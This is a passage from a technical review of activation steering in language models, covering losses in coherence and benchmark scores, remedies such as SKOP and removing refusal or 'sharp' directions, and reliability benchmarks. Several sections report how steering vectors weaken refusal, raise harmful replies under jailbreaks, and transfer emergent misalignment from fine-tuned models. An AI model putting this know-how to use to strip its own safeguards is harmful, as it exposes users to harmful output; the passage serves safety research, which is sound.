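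Steering against a model's own preference doesn't explain the loss of coherence in both pairs of values. It could explain the self-direction results, since the models leaned towards self-direction before any steering. But the Llama models mildly favoured universalism over power, and they collapsed when steered towards universalism. When the user also favoured universalism, the 8B model's coherence fell to 24.5, compared with 84.8 when steering and the user both pushed towards power.

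### Methods that reduce the damage

Some of the damage from query steering has a cause specific enough to suggest a remedy. But query steering acts only by changing attention, so the obvious remedy, removing every part of the vector that changes attention, would also stop the steering. Luo and colleagues found that steering largely stopped working once they removed the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation among keys.

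Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP) removes less. It first runs the unsteered model on ordinary maths, reasoning and instruction-following tasks. For each attention head, it separates the few tokens that receive 80% of the attention from the rest, and finds the main directions in which the two groups' keys differ. It then subtracts the steering vector's projections onto those directions. The resulting vector can still shift attention within each group, but it shifts much less from the important tokens to the unimportant ones. SKOP applies this correction only to the 20% of heads most prone to that shift and uses the original vector in the others.

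The table compares it with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The first column is the power-seeking score, from 1 to 4, after steering towards power-seeking. The second is the TruthfulQA score after steering towards truthfulness. The third is the average score on four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, science questions, common sense and maths. The last is the score on the maths benchmark, GSM8K, alone.

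| Method | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | Four benchmarks | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 60 | 75.2 |
| LoRA | 2.31 | 55.4 | 34 | 29.0 |
| CAA | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 27 | 22.5 |
| CAST (conditional) | 2.04 | 58.2 | 39 | 41.8 |
| SADI (adapts to the input) | 2.58 | 75.9 | 45 | 58.6 |
| Angular steering | 2.13 | 56.9 | 50 | 60.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55 | 66.6 |

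SKOP reduced the average loss on the four benchmarks from 33 points to 4 and kept nearly all of the effect of ordinary query steering. SADI, which builds its vector from the input, raised TruthfulQA by 10 points more than SKOP did but lost 10 points on the benchmarks.

The losses for the other methods are probably larger than a careful developer would see, because the team chose each strength for its effect on the target behaviour without considering these losses. For methods that act on attention heads, they also steered every head, whereas inference-time intervention normally steers only a few. With CAA at these settings, the model answered 25% of the science questions correctly, no better than guessing.

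In a test of one formatting task on one model, the benefit of SKOP grew with the length of the input. The researchers steered the model to put its replies in quotation marks while it looked for a fact hidden in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. As the input grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, compliance with the format fell from 88.5% to 36.4% with ordinary query steering and from 84.6% to 71.6% with SKOP.

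SKOP doesn't yet help with the most common kind of steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream. That vector changes the queries, the keys, the information that attention passes on and the input to the feed-forward networks, so there is no single term to correct. For these vectors, the better-tested options are to steer less often or less strongly. Eshraghi and colleagues kept perplexity almost at its unsteered level by steering only a selected half of the tokens. Adaptive CAA helped in the conversations too, but Qwen's coherence still fell by almost half. A developer can also decide how much loss is acceptable before choosing a strength.

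### When steering may be worth the cost

The strongest argument for accepting these losses is that a developer can adjust steering strength more finely than the wording of a prompt. Yang and colleagues found prompting better overall, but they still consider steering useful because adjusting its strength can produce strong effects.

Prompts can't always produce those effects. On the smaller Gemma model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31, compared with 0.96 for the model-written prompt and 0.77 for the fixed prompt. This advantage may shrink as models get better at following instructions, since the fixed prompt slightly outperformed A-PSR on the larger model. But Auto Steer changed a 70-billion-parameter model's behaviour on exam questions when a prompt hardly did, so model size alone doesn't determine which method works better.

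A steering vector also takes up no room in the context window, the text a model can process at once. A 300-token instruction uses that space in every request, and its influence can fade as the conversation grows. When Liscio and colleagues used a system prompt to make Llama 3.1 8B favour power over universalism, the model had drifted back to universalism by the seventh turn, even though the user also argued for power. With CAA, the preference weakened but didn't reverse for long, and coherence fell by about 8 points.

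Failures can also be easier to detect with steering than with prompting. The prompted model stayed fluent as it drifted, so someone reading any single reply would have seen nothing wrong. A steered model that collapses into repetition is useless, but an automatic check can detect the repetition and switch the vector off.

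## Changes in safety behaviour that nobody aimed for

Steering can change a model's safety behaviour even when its replies stay fluent and its exam scores don't drop. For example, a vector for openness to new experiences may make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and a developer who tests only for openness and fluency won't notice the change.

### How two behaviours become entangled

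Two behaviours are entangled if changing one also changes the other. In activation steering, this can happen when the vector for one behaviour has a projection onto the direction for the other. Cosine similarity measures the overlap regardless of length:

cos(*v*, *r*) = (*v* · *r*) / (|*v*| |*r*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If *r* is the refusal direction, adding a steering vector *v* scaled by *α* changes an activation's projection onto *r* by *α*|*v*| cos(*v*, *r*).

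In an invented example with two coordinates, the first represents openness and the second refusal, so *r* is (0, 1). The openness vector (4, −3) has length 5 and a cosine similarity of −0.6 with *r*. Adding it raises openness by 4 and lowers refusal by 3. Subtracting it does the reverse, so a developer who subtracted it to make a model less open would also make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

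A much smaller overlap can still matter if the vector is long. Adding a vector of length 10 that has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with the refusal direction lowers the projection onto that direction by 1. In the earlier example of refusal scores, a shift of that size raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 7% to 31%.

The unwanted component may come from the contrast texts, for instance if the open characters agree to things more often than the others do. Better texts would fix that, but they would not help if the model's own directions for openness and refusal overlap.

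### SteeringSafety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured entanglement with 18 datasets on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each model towards five targets:

- refusing fewer harmful requests
- contradicting a supplied text less often
- making fewer unsupported factual claims
- giving fewer stereotyped answers
- agreeing less with toxic statements about demographic groups

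For each target, they also measured the effect on the other targets and on behaviours they never steered, such as sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as a person, prolonging conversations, reasoning, belief in common misconceptions, moral judgement and political views. They also tested for "sneaking", where the model alters a user's opinion when asked only to rephrase it.

The team compared five methods. Two remove a difference-of-means direction from the activations, one by setting the projection to zero and the other by setting it to its average on texts without the behaviour. CAA adds a difference of means, and the remaining two add a first principal component. The benchmark summarises the side effects as

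entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average covers the datasets outside the target. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling. If three scores change by 6, −6 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 4.9. The measure counts improvements as well as harm, since a developer didn't ask for either.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal worsened moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Average shifts in social behaviours and in moral and political judgement were much smaller, at more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models.

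Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, whereas other studies found heavy losses on maths and exam questions. Siu and colleagues' standard setup may explain the difference, because it discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The models also had to answer at once, in at most 64 tokens, so errors had little chance to build up.

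The side effects were hard to predict from the behaviour being steered. Steering against contradictions of a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Suppressing refusal made Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgement but had little effect on either in Qwen. The side effects also depended on the steering method. In Llama, steering with either CAA or a principal component reduced unsupported claims, but CAA increased contradictions of the supplied text while the principal component reduced them.

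Steering against hallucination had a particularly poor trade-off between effectiveness and side effects. The researchers divided each method's effectiveness (the share of the possible improvement it achieved) by its entanglement. The best method for suppressing refusal scored between 6 and 10 in all three models, while no method for reducing hallucination scored above 1.8. An intervention that sounds harmless can therefore have worse side effects relative to its benefit than one that deliberately removes a safeguard.

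Conditional steering improved the trade-off for most targets. It worked less well for bias because the test for when to steer also triggered on prompts that needed no steering. Llama still had side effects. Steering it conditionally against contradictions made it more willing to answer harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral judgement. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition is the cause, but their experiments didn't test this.

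### CAA vectors on JailbreakBench

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the geometric explanation for one safety behaviour, refusal, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They built CAA vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and coordinating with other AIs. They used these to steer Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with and without simple jailbreaks, at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Another model judged whether the replies were harmful.

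Depending on the behaviour being steered, steering raised the share of harmful replies by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was typically below 15 points for plain requests, but increases often exceeded 30 points when a jailbreak was used, so testing with plain requests alone would miss most of the damage. In the two largest models, accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 3.2 points, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain these changes.

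A behaviour's name did not reliably predict how its vector would affect safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the share of harmful replies, as we might expect if they make a model more compliant. But the vector for coordinating with other AIs lowered that share, as did one for opposing LGBTQ rights. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased over-refusal in the Qwen models, so the apparent gain in safety came at least partly from refusing more requests of all kinds.

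The vectors' cosine similarities with the refusal direction fit these results better than their names do. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction increased harmful replies, and vectors that pointed along it reduced them. With one of the jailbreaks, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest. Each figure is based on only nine vectors.

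The relationship was also steeper in larger models, which Li, Fastowski and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity to overlap with refusal. However, they used the same multipliers for every model without adjusting for the size of its activations. If the vectors in larger models were longer relative to the activations, the steering was stronger there, which could also explain the steeper relationship.

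Overlap may not be the only cause. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that random directions and directions for harmless concepts can also weaken refusal, so some of the loss in the audit could come simply from disturbing the activations. But disturbance alone doesn't easily explain why some vectors strengthened refusal, or why reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

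### Removing the shared component

If the overlap causes the problem, a developer can remove it from the vector before steering:

*v*′ = *v* − (*r* · *v*) *r*

This applies directional ablation to the steering vector instead of the activation, so it leaves the model's own refusal signal in place. In the invented example, the steering vector changes from (4, −3) to (4, 0), so it still raises openness but no longer lowers refusal.

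The correction did much less in the audit, where it reduced the average change in harmful replies by about 15–25% in most of the models and by 11% in the smallest. This is surprising given how well cosine similarity predicted the changes. A likely reason is that vectors pointing against the measured refusal direction also contain other components that weaken refusal, which the correction doesn't remove. This would fit Joad and colleagues' finding that many different directions can make a model refuse. Later layers may also turn what is left of the vector into a signal against refusal.

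In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) therefore used gradient descent to find a single direction to remove from the steering vector. Removing it keeps refusal words at least as likely on harmful requests as they are without steering. They constrained the search so that the corrected vector still steers the target behaviour much as the original did and does not increase refusals of harmless requests. Whenever the search violates one of these constraints, the method gives that constraint more weight. They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name.

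The table shows the average share of harmful replies with CAA vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The average covers plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which the researchers hadn't used to find the direction.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
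| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in harmful replies in Qwen 14B, but only 13% in Qwen 7B and 15% in Llama. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the increase in Llama and brought the rate in the Qwen models below its original level. In Llama's worst case, the share of harmful replies fell from 51.2% to 8.3%.

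The corrected vectors kept most of their intended effect. On average, they changed the target behaviour 105% as much as the original vectors did in Qwen 7B, 113% as much in Llama and 88% as much in Qwen 14B. Over-refusal hardly changed on ordinary instructions. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, it was at most 4.2 points higher than with the original vector.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. The Qwen results don't quite show this, because removing only the harmful part should return a model to its unsteered level, and these results fall below it. The search rewards extra refusal, and removing a well-chosen direction can add some. Suppose a vector's first coordinate measures openness and its second measures refusal. Removing the unit direction (0.6, −0.8) from the openness vector (4, −3) leaves (1.12, 0.84),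 which becomes (4, 3) when scaled back to the original length of 5. The new vector increases openness as much as before, but it now pushes towards refusal instead of away from it.

The two constraints limit this extra refusal. Dropping both for the corrigibility vector in Llama raised over-refusal by 50 points and reversed the intended effect. In a test with the power-seeking vector in Qwen 7B, removing two directions instead of one reduced harmful replies slightly further but cut the intended effect by more than half. Removing four or eight was no better than removing one.

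Subtracting the refusal direction from a steering vector may not prevent changes in refusal if the model computes refusal nonlinearly. Suppose that a later layer multiplies a harm coordinate by an alertness coordinate to get a refusal score. A harmful request with values 3 and 1 scores 3, and a harmless request with values 0 and 1 scores 0. Alertness is the same for both, so the usual refusal direction, harmful minus harmless, doesn't contain it. A vector for a relaxed tone that lowers alertness to 0.5 halves the harmful request's score. This vector has zero cosine similarity with the refusal direction, so subtracting that direction leaves it unchanged.

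Learning a direction could reveal the role of alertness in this example. But if the relaxed tone depends on lower alertness, removing that component would also remove the intended effect. In a real model, the harmful component might also vary with the request or the steering strength, and then no fixed subtraction would always work.

Li and Kasneci searched for their directions at low strengths, where they expected the model's response to be roughly linear. The correction still worked at up to three times those strengths in the smaller models and six times in Qwen 14B. Within those ranges, the share of harmful replies was never more than 5 percentage points above the unsteered level in any of the three models. Stronger steering could bring the problem back. The correction also targets only refusal, so it can't be relied on to prevent changes in sycophancy, bias or political views.

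### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

Narrow training can cause broad changes in behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector can transfer such a change from the fine-tuned model to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

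Their vector is the average difference between the two models' activations on the same prompts:

*v* = average of (*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original))

This vector comes from comparing two models' activations on the same text, rather than one model's activations on two kinds of text as with an ordinary concept vector. It therefore contains whatever training changed, and someone has to train a model on bad examples before computing it.

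The researchers used vectors from training on insecure code and tested six open models on two benchmarks of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. They counted only replies that were both harmful and coherent. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, StrongREJECT | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
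| Qwen3.5-27B, HEx-PHI | 0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, StrongREJECT | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, HEx-PHI | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, StrongREJECT | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |

In all six models, the vector produced more harmful replies than the fine-tuning it came from. Steered Qwen3.5-27B gave more harmful replies than the original model in all 16 request categories in the two benchmarks. The steered models' harmful replies also contained less irrelevant code than those of the fine-tuned models. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects in Qwen3.5-27B.

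The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because the researchers added the vector at three times its original length. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, adding it at its original length produced harmful replies to only 0.3% of requests. The share peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5. Only 4 of the 313 replies at that highest strength were coherent enough to count, so the zero doesn't mean the model had become safe again.

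Both benchmarks also consist of harmful requests, so the results mainly show a broad loss of refusal, which is narrower than the term "misalignment" suggests. Earlier work on emergent misalignment found that a fine-tuned model could express harmful views in answer to open-ended questions while still refusing direct harmful requests. A vector that weakens refusal doesn't necessarily give a model such views.

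Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause comparable increases, which suggests that the effect depends on what the training taught the model. Cao and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence that an ordinary vector for sentiment or honesty would cause the same broad change, and they don't extend their conclusion to arbitrary steering vectors.

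## Failures across prompts, models and domains

A steering vector that strengthens the target behaviour on average may still weaken it on many individual inputs, and a vector that works with one kind of prompt may have little effect with another.

### Gains on average, losses on single inputs

Researchers usually study this with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the target behaviour and the other doesn't. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The model's preference for the behaviour is

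*m* = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

and the effect of steering on a question is the change in *m*. Suppose a developer steers ten prompts and *m* changes by 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −2. The average change is 0.8, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of the target answer by about 2.2, so the vector looks like a success. But on four of the ten prompts, steering made the behaviour less likely. This is anti-steering, a shift opposite to the intended one on a given input. It doesn't always change the answer. If *m* falls from 3 to 2, the model still picks the target answer, but if it falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the model switches to the other one.

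Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies from input to input. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets about traits, opinions and risky behaviours, and used them to steer the chat models Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they fitted a straight line to the resulting values of *m*. The slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means anti-steering. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. In some of the hardest datasets to steer, the inputs formed two clusters, and steering worked on one but had the opposite effect on the other.

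Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked more closely at 36 such datasets in Llama 2 7B, using 250 contrast pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, which is roughly what a vector with no consistent effect would produce. These figures count every wrong-way shift equally, however small.

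The team also tried seven ways of writing the contrast texts, using different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and a final answer token. The average rate of anti-steering stayed between 29% and 43%, and no format was clearly best. The vectors differed a great deal between formats, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, the choice of source text mattered much more, but that study judged whole replies from newer models rather than the logits of two answer tokens.

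### "Yes", "No" and the answer letters

Part of the variation comes from how a question presents its answers. Tan and colleagues balanced their contrast pairs to keep any preference for A or B, or for "Yes" or "No", out of the vector, but steering still tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes". Whether A or B worked better depended on the dataset. A vector for accepting changes to the model's goals worked better when the target answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A.

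They call this steerability bias. It concerns how far steering can move the model, so correcting the model's starting preference for one letter wouldn't remove it. In the ten-prompt example, the target answer might be "Yes" in the six prompts that improved and "No" in the other four. A developer who tested only questions of the first kind would see no failures. In some datasets, these two biases explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

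### Agreement and separation in the contrast pairs

A developer can estimate how reliable a vector will be from the activations that produced it. Braun and colleagues tested two measures. Directional agreement compares the difference within each contrast pair, *dᵢ* = *hᵢ*⁺ − *hᵢ*⁻, with the steering vector *v*:

agreement = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*dᵢ*, *v*)

If two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. Both averages point in the same direction, but the second describes neither of its pairs well.

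The other measure is the discriminability index *d*′. It uses the projections of the two groups of activations onto the direction of the steering vector, where *p̄* is a group's average projection and *s* its standard deviation:

*d*′ = |*p̄*₊ − *p̄*₋| / √((*s*₊² + *s*₋²)/2)

Suppose the activations in each group are normally distributed and the averages are 2 apart. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, *d*′ is 4, and a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2% of the activations. If the standard deviation is 2, *d*′ is 1, and the threshold would misclassify about 31%.

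Across the 36 datasets, both measures correlated significantly with a larger average effect and with fewer anti-steered inputs. This makes sense because CAA adds the same vector to every activation, and one vector can suit all inputs only if the behaviour changes their activations in roughly the same way.

Some of the correlation with effect size may come from the length of the steering vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, found that the differences within pairs were longer in the more steerable datasets. Averaging differences that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector. In the example, all four differences have the same length, but the average (3, 0) is three times as long as the average (1, 0). The experiments added each vector at its original length, so the more steerable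 datasets were also steered with longer vectors. However, longer vectors don't easily explain why fewer inputs moved the wrong way.

More contrast pairs of the same kind probably wouldn't help. Braun drew random subsets from 500 pairs and found that, in most datasets, 150 were enough to give a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from all 500. The vectors made from 250 pairs would therefore probably have changed little with more pairs, yet they still moved a third of the inputs the wrong way. Braun concludes that a fixed shift is too simple for many behaviours.

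### Predicting steerability in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work in September 2026 to six newer models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |*v*|² / (total variance of the positive group + total variance of the negative group)

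The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. If *v* is (3, 0) and each group has variances of 1 and 2 in its two coordinates, each group's total variance is 3 and the ratio is 9/(3 + 3) = 1.5. Unlike *d*′, the ratio also includes noise at right angles to the steering vector.

The table shows the correlation of steerability with this ratio and three other measures, across all combinations of dataset and layer. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences within pairs occupy.

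| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Directional agreement | Manifold capacity | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Across all six models combined, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers removed differences between datasets, which suggests the ratio can help a developer choose a layer for a given behaviour. It was also 0.74 after they removed differences between layers, so the ratio can help predict which behaviours will respond to steering.

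To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations from known directions, one for the concept and many for noise. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true concept direction. Its correlation with the number of noise directions active at once was much weaker, at −0.33, and it had almost none with how much the directions overlapped. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector is far from the concept's true direction. But the artificial activations were built with a single concept direction, so they can't test Braun's explanation that the concept doesn't have one.

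These measures rank datasets and layers but don't identify the individual inputs that steering will push the wrong way. Neither study tested whether the measures predict whether steering succeeds in free text.

### The steering Hessian

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, proposed in October 2026 that a small part of the vector causes much of the trouble. Their method starts with a token that signals the behaviour at the start of a reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The loss is

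*L*(*v*) = −log *P*(token)

averaged over 12 prompts, so a lower loss means that the behaviour is more likely. They then ask how the loss changes if they move the steering vector a small distance *t* along a unit vector *u*:

*L*(*v* + *tu*) ≈ *L*(*v*) + *gt* + ½*ct*²

The slope *g* gives the immediate effect, and the curvature *c* measures how quickly the slope changes. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of *v*, and it gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Azizi and colleagues call the 15 with the strongest curvature the sharp directions.

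A push along a sharp direction, where the loss has high curvature, can raise the loss even when a tiny push would lower it. Suppose the slope is −1 along two directions, and the curvature is 2 along the first and 200 along the second. A push of 0.1 along the first changes the loss by −0.1 + 0.01 = −0.09, which is an improvement. The same push along the second changes it by −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, which makes the behaviour less likely. Azizi and colleagues add that the later layers greatly amplify pushes along sharp directions, by amounts that vary from input to input.

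The last step subtracts the vector's projections onto the sharp directions. These projections account for only 1–5% of a CAA vector's squared length. For instance, if the vector is (10, 2) and the second coordinate is the sharp direction, the projection accounts for 4/104 of the squared length, or about 4%. Subtracting it leaves (10, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each. They scaled the sharp part to full length and steered with it alone. Across the 36 conditions, between 53% and 100% of inputs counted as anti-steered. For refusal in Llama, the rate was 100% at all three layers tested.

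These rates are less striking than they look, because random directions also scored 60–86% in most conditions. In 19 of the 36 conditions, the rate for the sharp part was no higher than 86%. The paper counts an input as anti-steered if the steered model gives the opposite token a higher probability than the target token. An input would count even if steering had no effect, as long as the model already favored the opposite token. The Llama results are good evidence that sharp directions do harm, but the Mistral results, at 60–89%, are not.

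Removing the sharp part gives better evidence, because it compares two nearly identical vectors. The team generated 50 replies in each of 25 conditions covering sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The corrected vector beat the original CAA vector in all 25. The largest gains were in refusal of harmful requests:

| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA without the sharp part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
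| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

In these two models, a vector meant to strengthen refusal weakened it. Reversing the vector at one of Qwen's layers gave a refusal rate of only 68%, compared with 98% for the corrected vector, so its direction wasn't simply backwards. The steering strength of 5 may be partly responsible. At a strength of 2, CAA did push Qwen towards refusal, making it fully refuse 53% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with only 6% for the corrected vector. Sharp directions may therefore matter most when steering is too strong.

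Computing the correction takes less than two minutes per layer on one GPU. The best number of directions to remove depends on the behaviour. For refusal in Qwen, removing one direction raised the rate from 44% to 90%. For sycophancy in Llama, removing five directions worked best, and removing 25 made the result worse.

### Changed instructions

A developer usually builds a vector with one set of prompts and uses it with others. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. In some tests, they built the vector from questions with one kind of instruction and applied it to questions with the opposite kind.

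Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually worked in the new one too, with a rank correlation between settings of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but steering was weaker on average. Transfer tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, though this relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. Even a weak relationship is inconvenient for developers, who often want a vector to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

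### FaithSteer-BENCH

A developer can't look for a new steering strength each time a user rewords a prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate calibration questions to choose one layer and one strength for each method and model, and keeps them fixed in every later test. It covers three versions of Llama 2, two of Gemma, and Qwen2.5-7B. It compares CAA, two methods based on principal components, and a probe method that adds a linear classifier's direction to the residual stream. All the tests are multiple-choice and cover eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and wanting to survive.

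The main measure is the average probability that the model gives to the target answer, which we can call the control score. A method has to pass three gates:

- **Control.** On ordinary questions, the control score must reach 0.70 and be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 percentage points, and the effect must vary little between questions.
- **Capability.** Average accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
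- **Robustness.** The control score must keep at least 80% of its value under the worst of six stress conditions.

In the first condition, the prompt presents the question as part of an evaluation by an AI governance body. The second adds a rule that the model must always side with humans and never coordinate with other AI systems. The third labels the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and the fourth translates the question into Chinese. The fifth encodes the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of unfamiliar characters. In the sixth, the researchers computed the vector from only 10% of the contrast data. None of these changes was designed to defeat a particular vector.

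Even without stress, steering at one fixed strength could have the opposite of its intended effect. In Llama 2 7B chat, three of the four methods lowered the control score for the survival instinct from 0.44 to between 0.30 and 0.32, and only CAA raised it, to 0.61. The main principal-component method also lowered this model's scores by 20 points on a reading comprehension exam and 14 on MMLU, averaged over the eight behaviours.

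The full three-gate results cover CAA and the probe method on refusal in four of the models. The table shows the control score under each stress condition as a percentage of the score without stress.

| Model and method | Role | Added rule | New labels | Chinese | Base64 | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, CAA | 104 | 82 | 103 | 94 | 66 | 104 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, probe | 94 | 77 | 96 | 92 | 66 | 99 |
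| Llama 2 13B chat, CAA | 115 | 100 | 103 | 89 | 64 | 99 |
| Llama 2 13B chat, probe | 117 | 103 | 105 | 91 | 65 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 92 | 83 | 92 | 85 | 76 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 98 | 91 | 92 | 94 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B, CAA | 107 | 83 | 97 | 103 | 83 | 98 |
| Gemma 7B, probe | 105 | 86 | 95 | 94 | 72 | 102 |

All eight combinations of method and model failed the first gate, which required the control score to rise by at least 0.15. In Llama 2 7B, for example, CAA raised it by 0.12, from 0.65 to 0.77. CAA passed the capability gate in all four models, while the probe method failed it in all four. Only CAA in Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

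That single pass is weak evidence of robustness. With Base64, every control score fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give, so a score that was already close to chance could not fall far. CAA had raised Gemma's score from 0.42 to only 0.58, and with Base64 it fell to 0.48, keeping 83% of its value. Llama 2 7B's score with CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and kept only 66%.

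Base64 may also have made the questions unreadable to the models. The benchmark doesn't report how the unsteered models did under the stress conditions, so we can't tell whether steering failed or the models didn't understand the questions. Without the Base64 condition, seven of the eight combinations would have passed the robustness gate.

The other conditions did less damage. Using a tenth of the examples lowered the control score by at most 2%. The role prompt and the new labels lowered it by at most 8%, translation by at most 15%, and the added rule by at most 23%. But even a small loss can be as large as the whole effect of steering. In Qwen, CAA raised the control score from 0.62 to 0.66 on English questions, and the steered score on Chinese questions was 0.56. Steering may still have helped if the unsteered model also scored lower in Chinese; otherwise, it had stopped working or had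 backfired. SteerScope, which did compare steered and unsteered models in each language, found that most methods kept their effect in translation but did more damage to relevance and fluency.

The missing baseline also makes the figures above 100% hard to interpret. The role prompt raised the control score of Llama 2 13B by 15–17%, perhaps because a model that is told it is being evaluated refuses more often, with or without steering. Ding and colleagues also report larger drops for hallucination in Llama 2 7B, but these are doubtful. Their hallucination scores without stress are identical to those for corrigibility under all four methods, which suggests a copying error.

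### New tasks and new models

Most of these conditions keep the question and change only how the prompt presents it. Changing the task can reduce a vector's effectiveness more. For example, the honesty directions of Herbster and colleagues and of Fayyazi and colleagues helped less or not at all in situations unlike the ones they came from.

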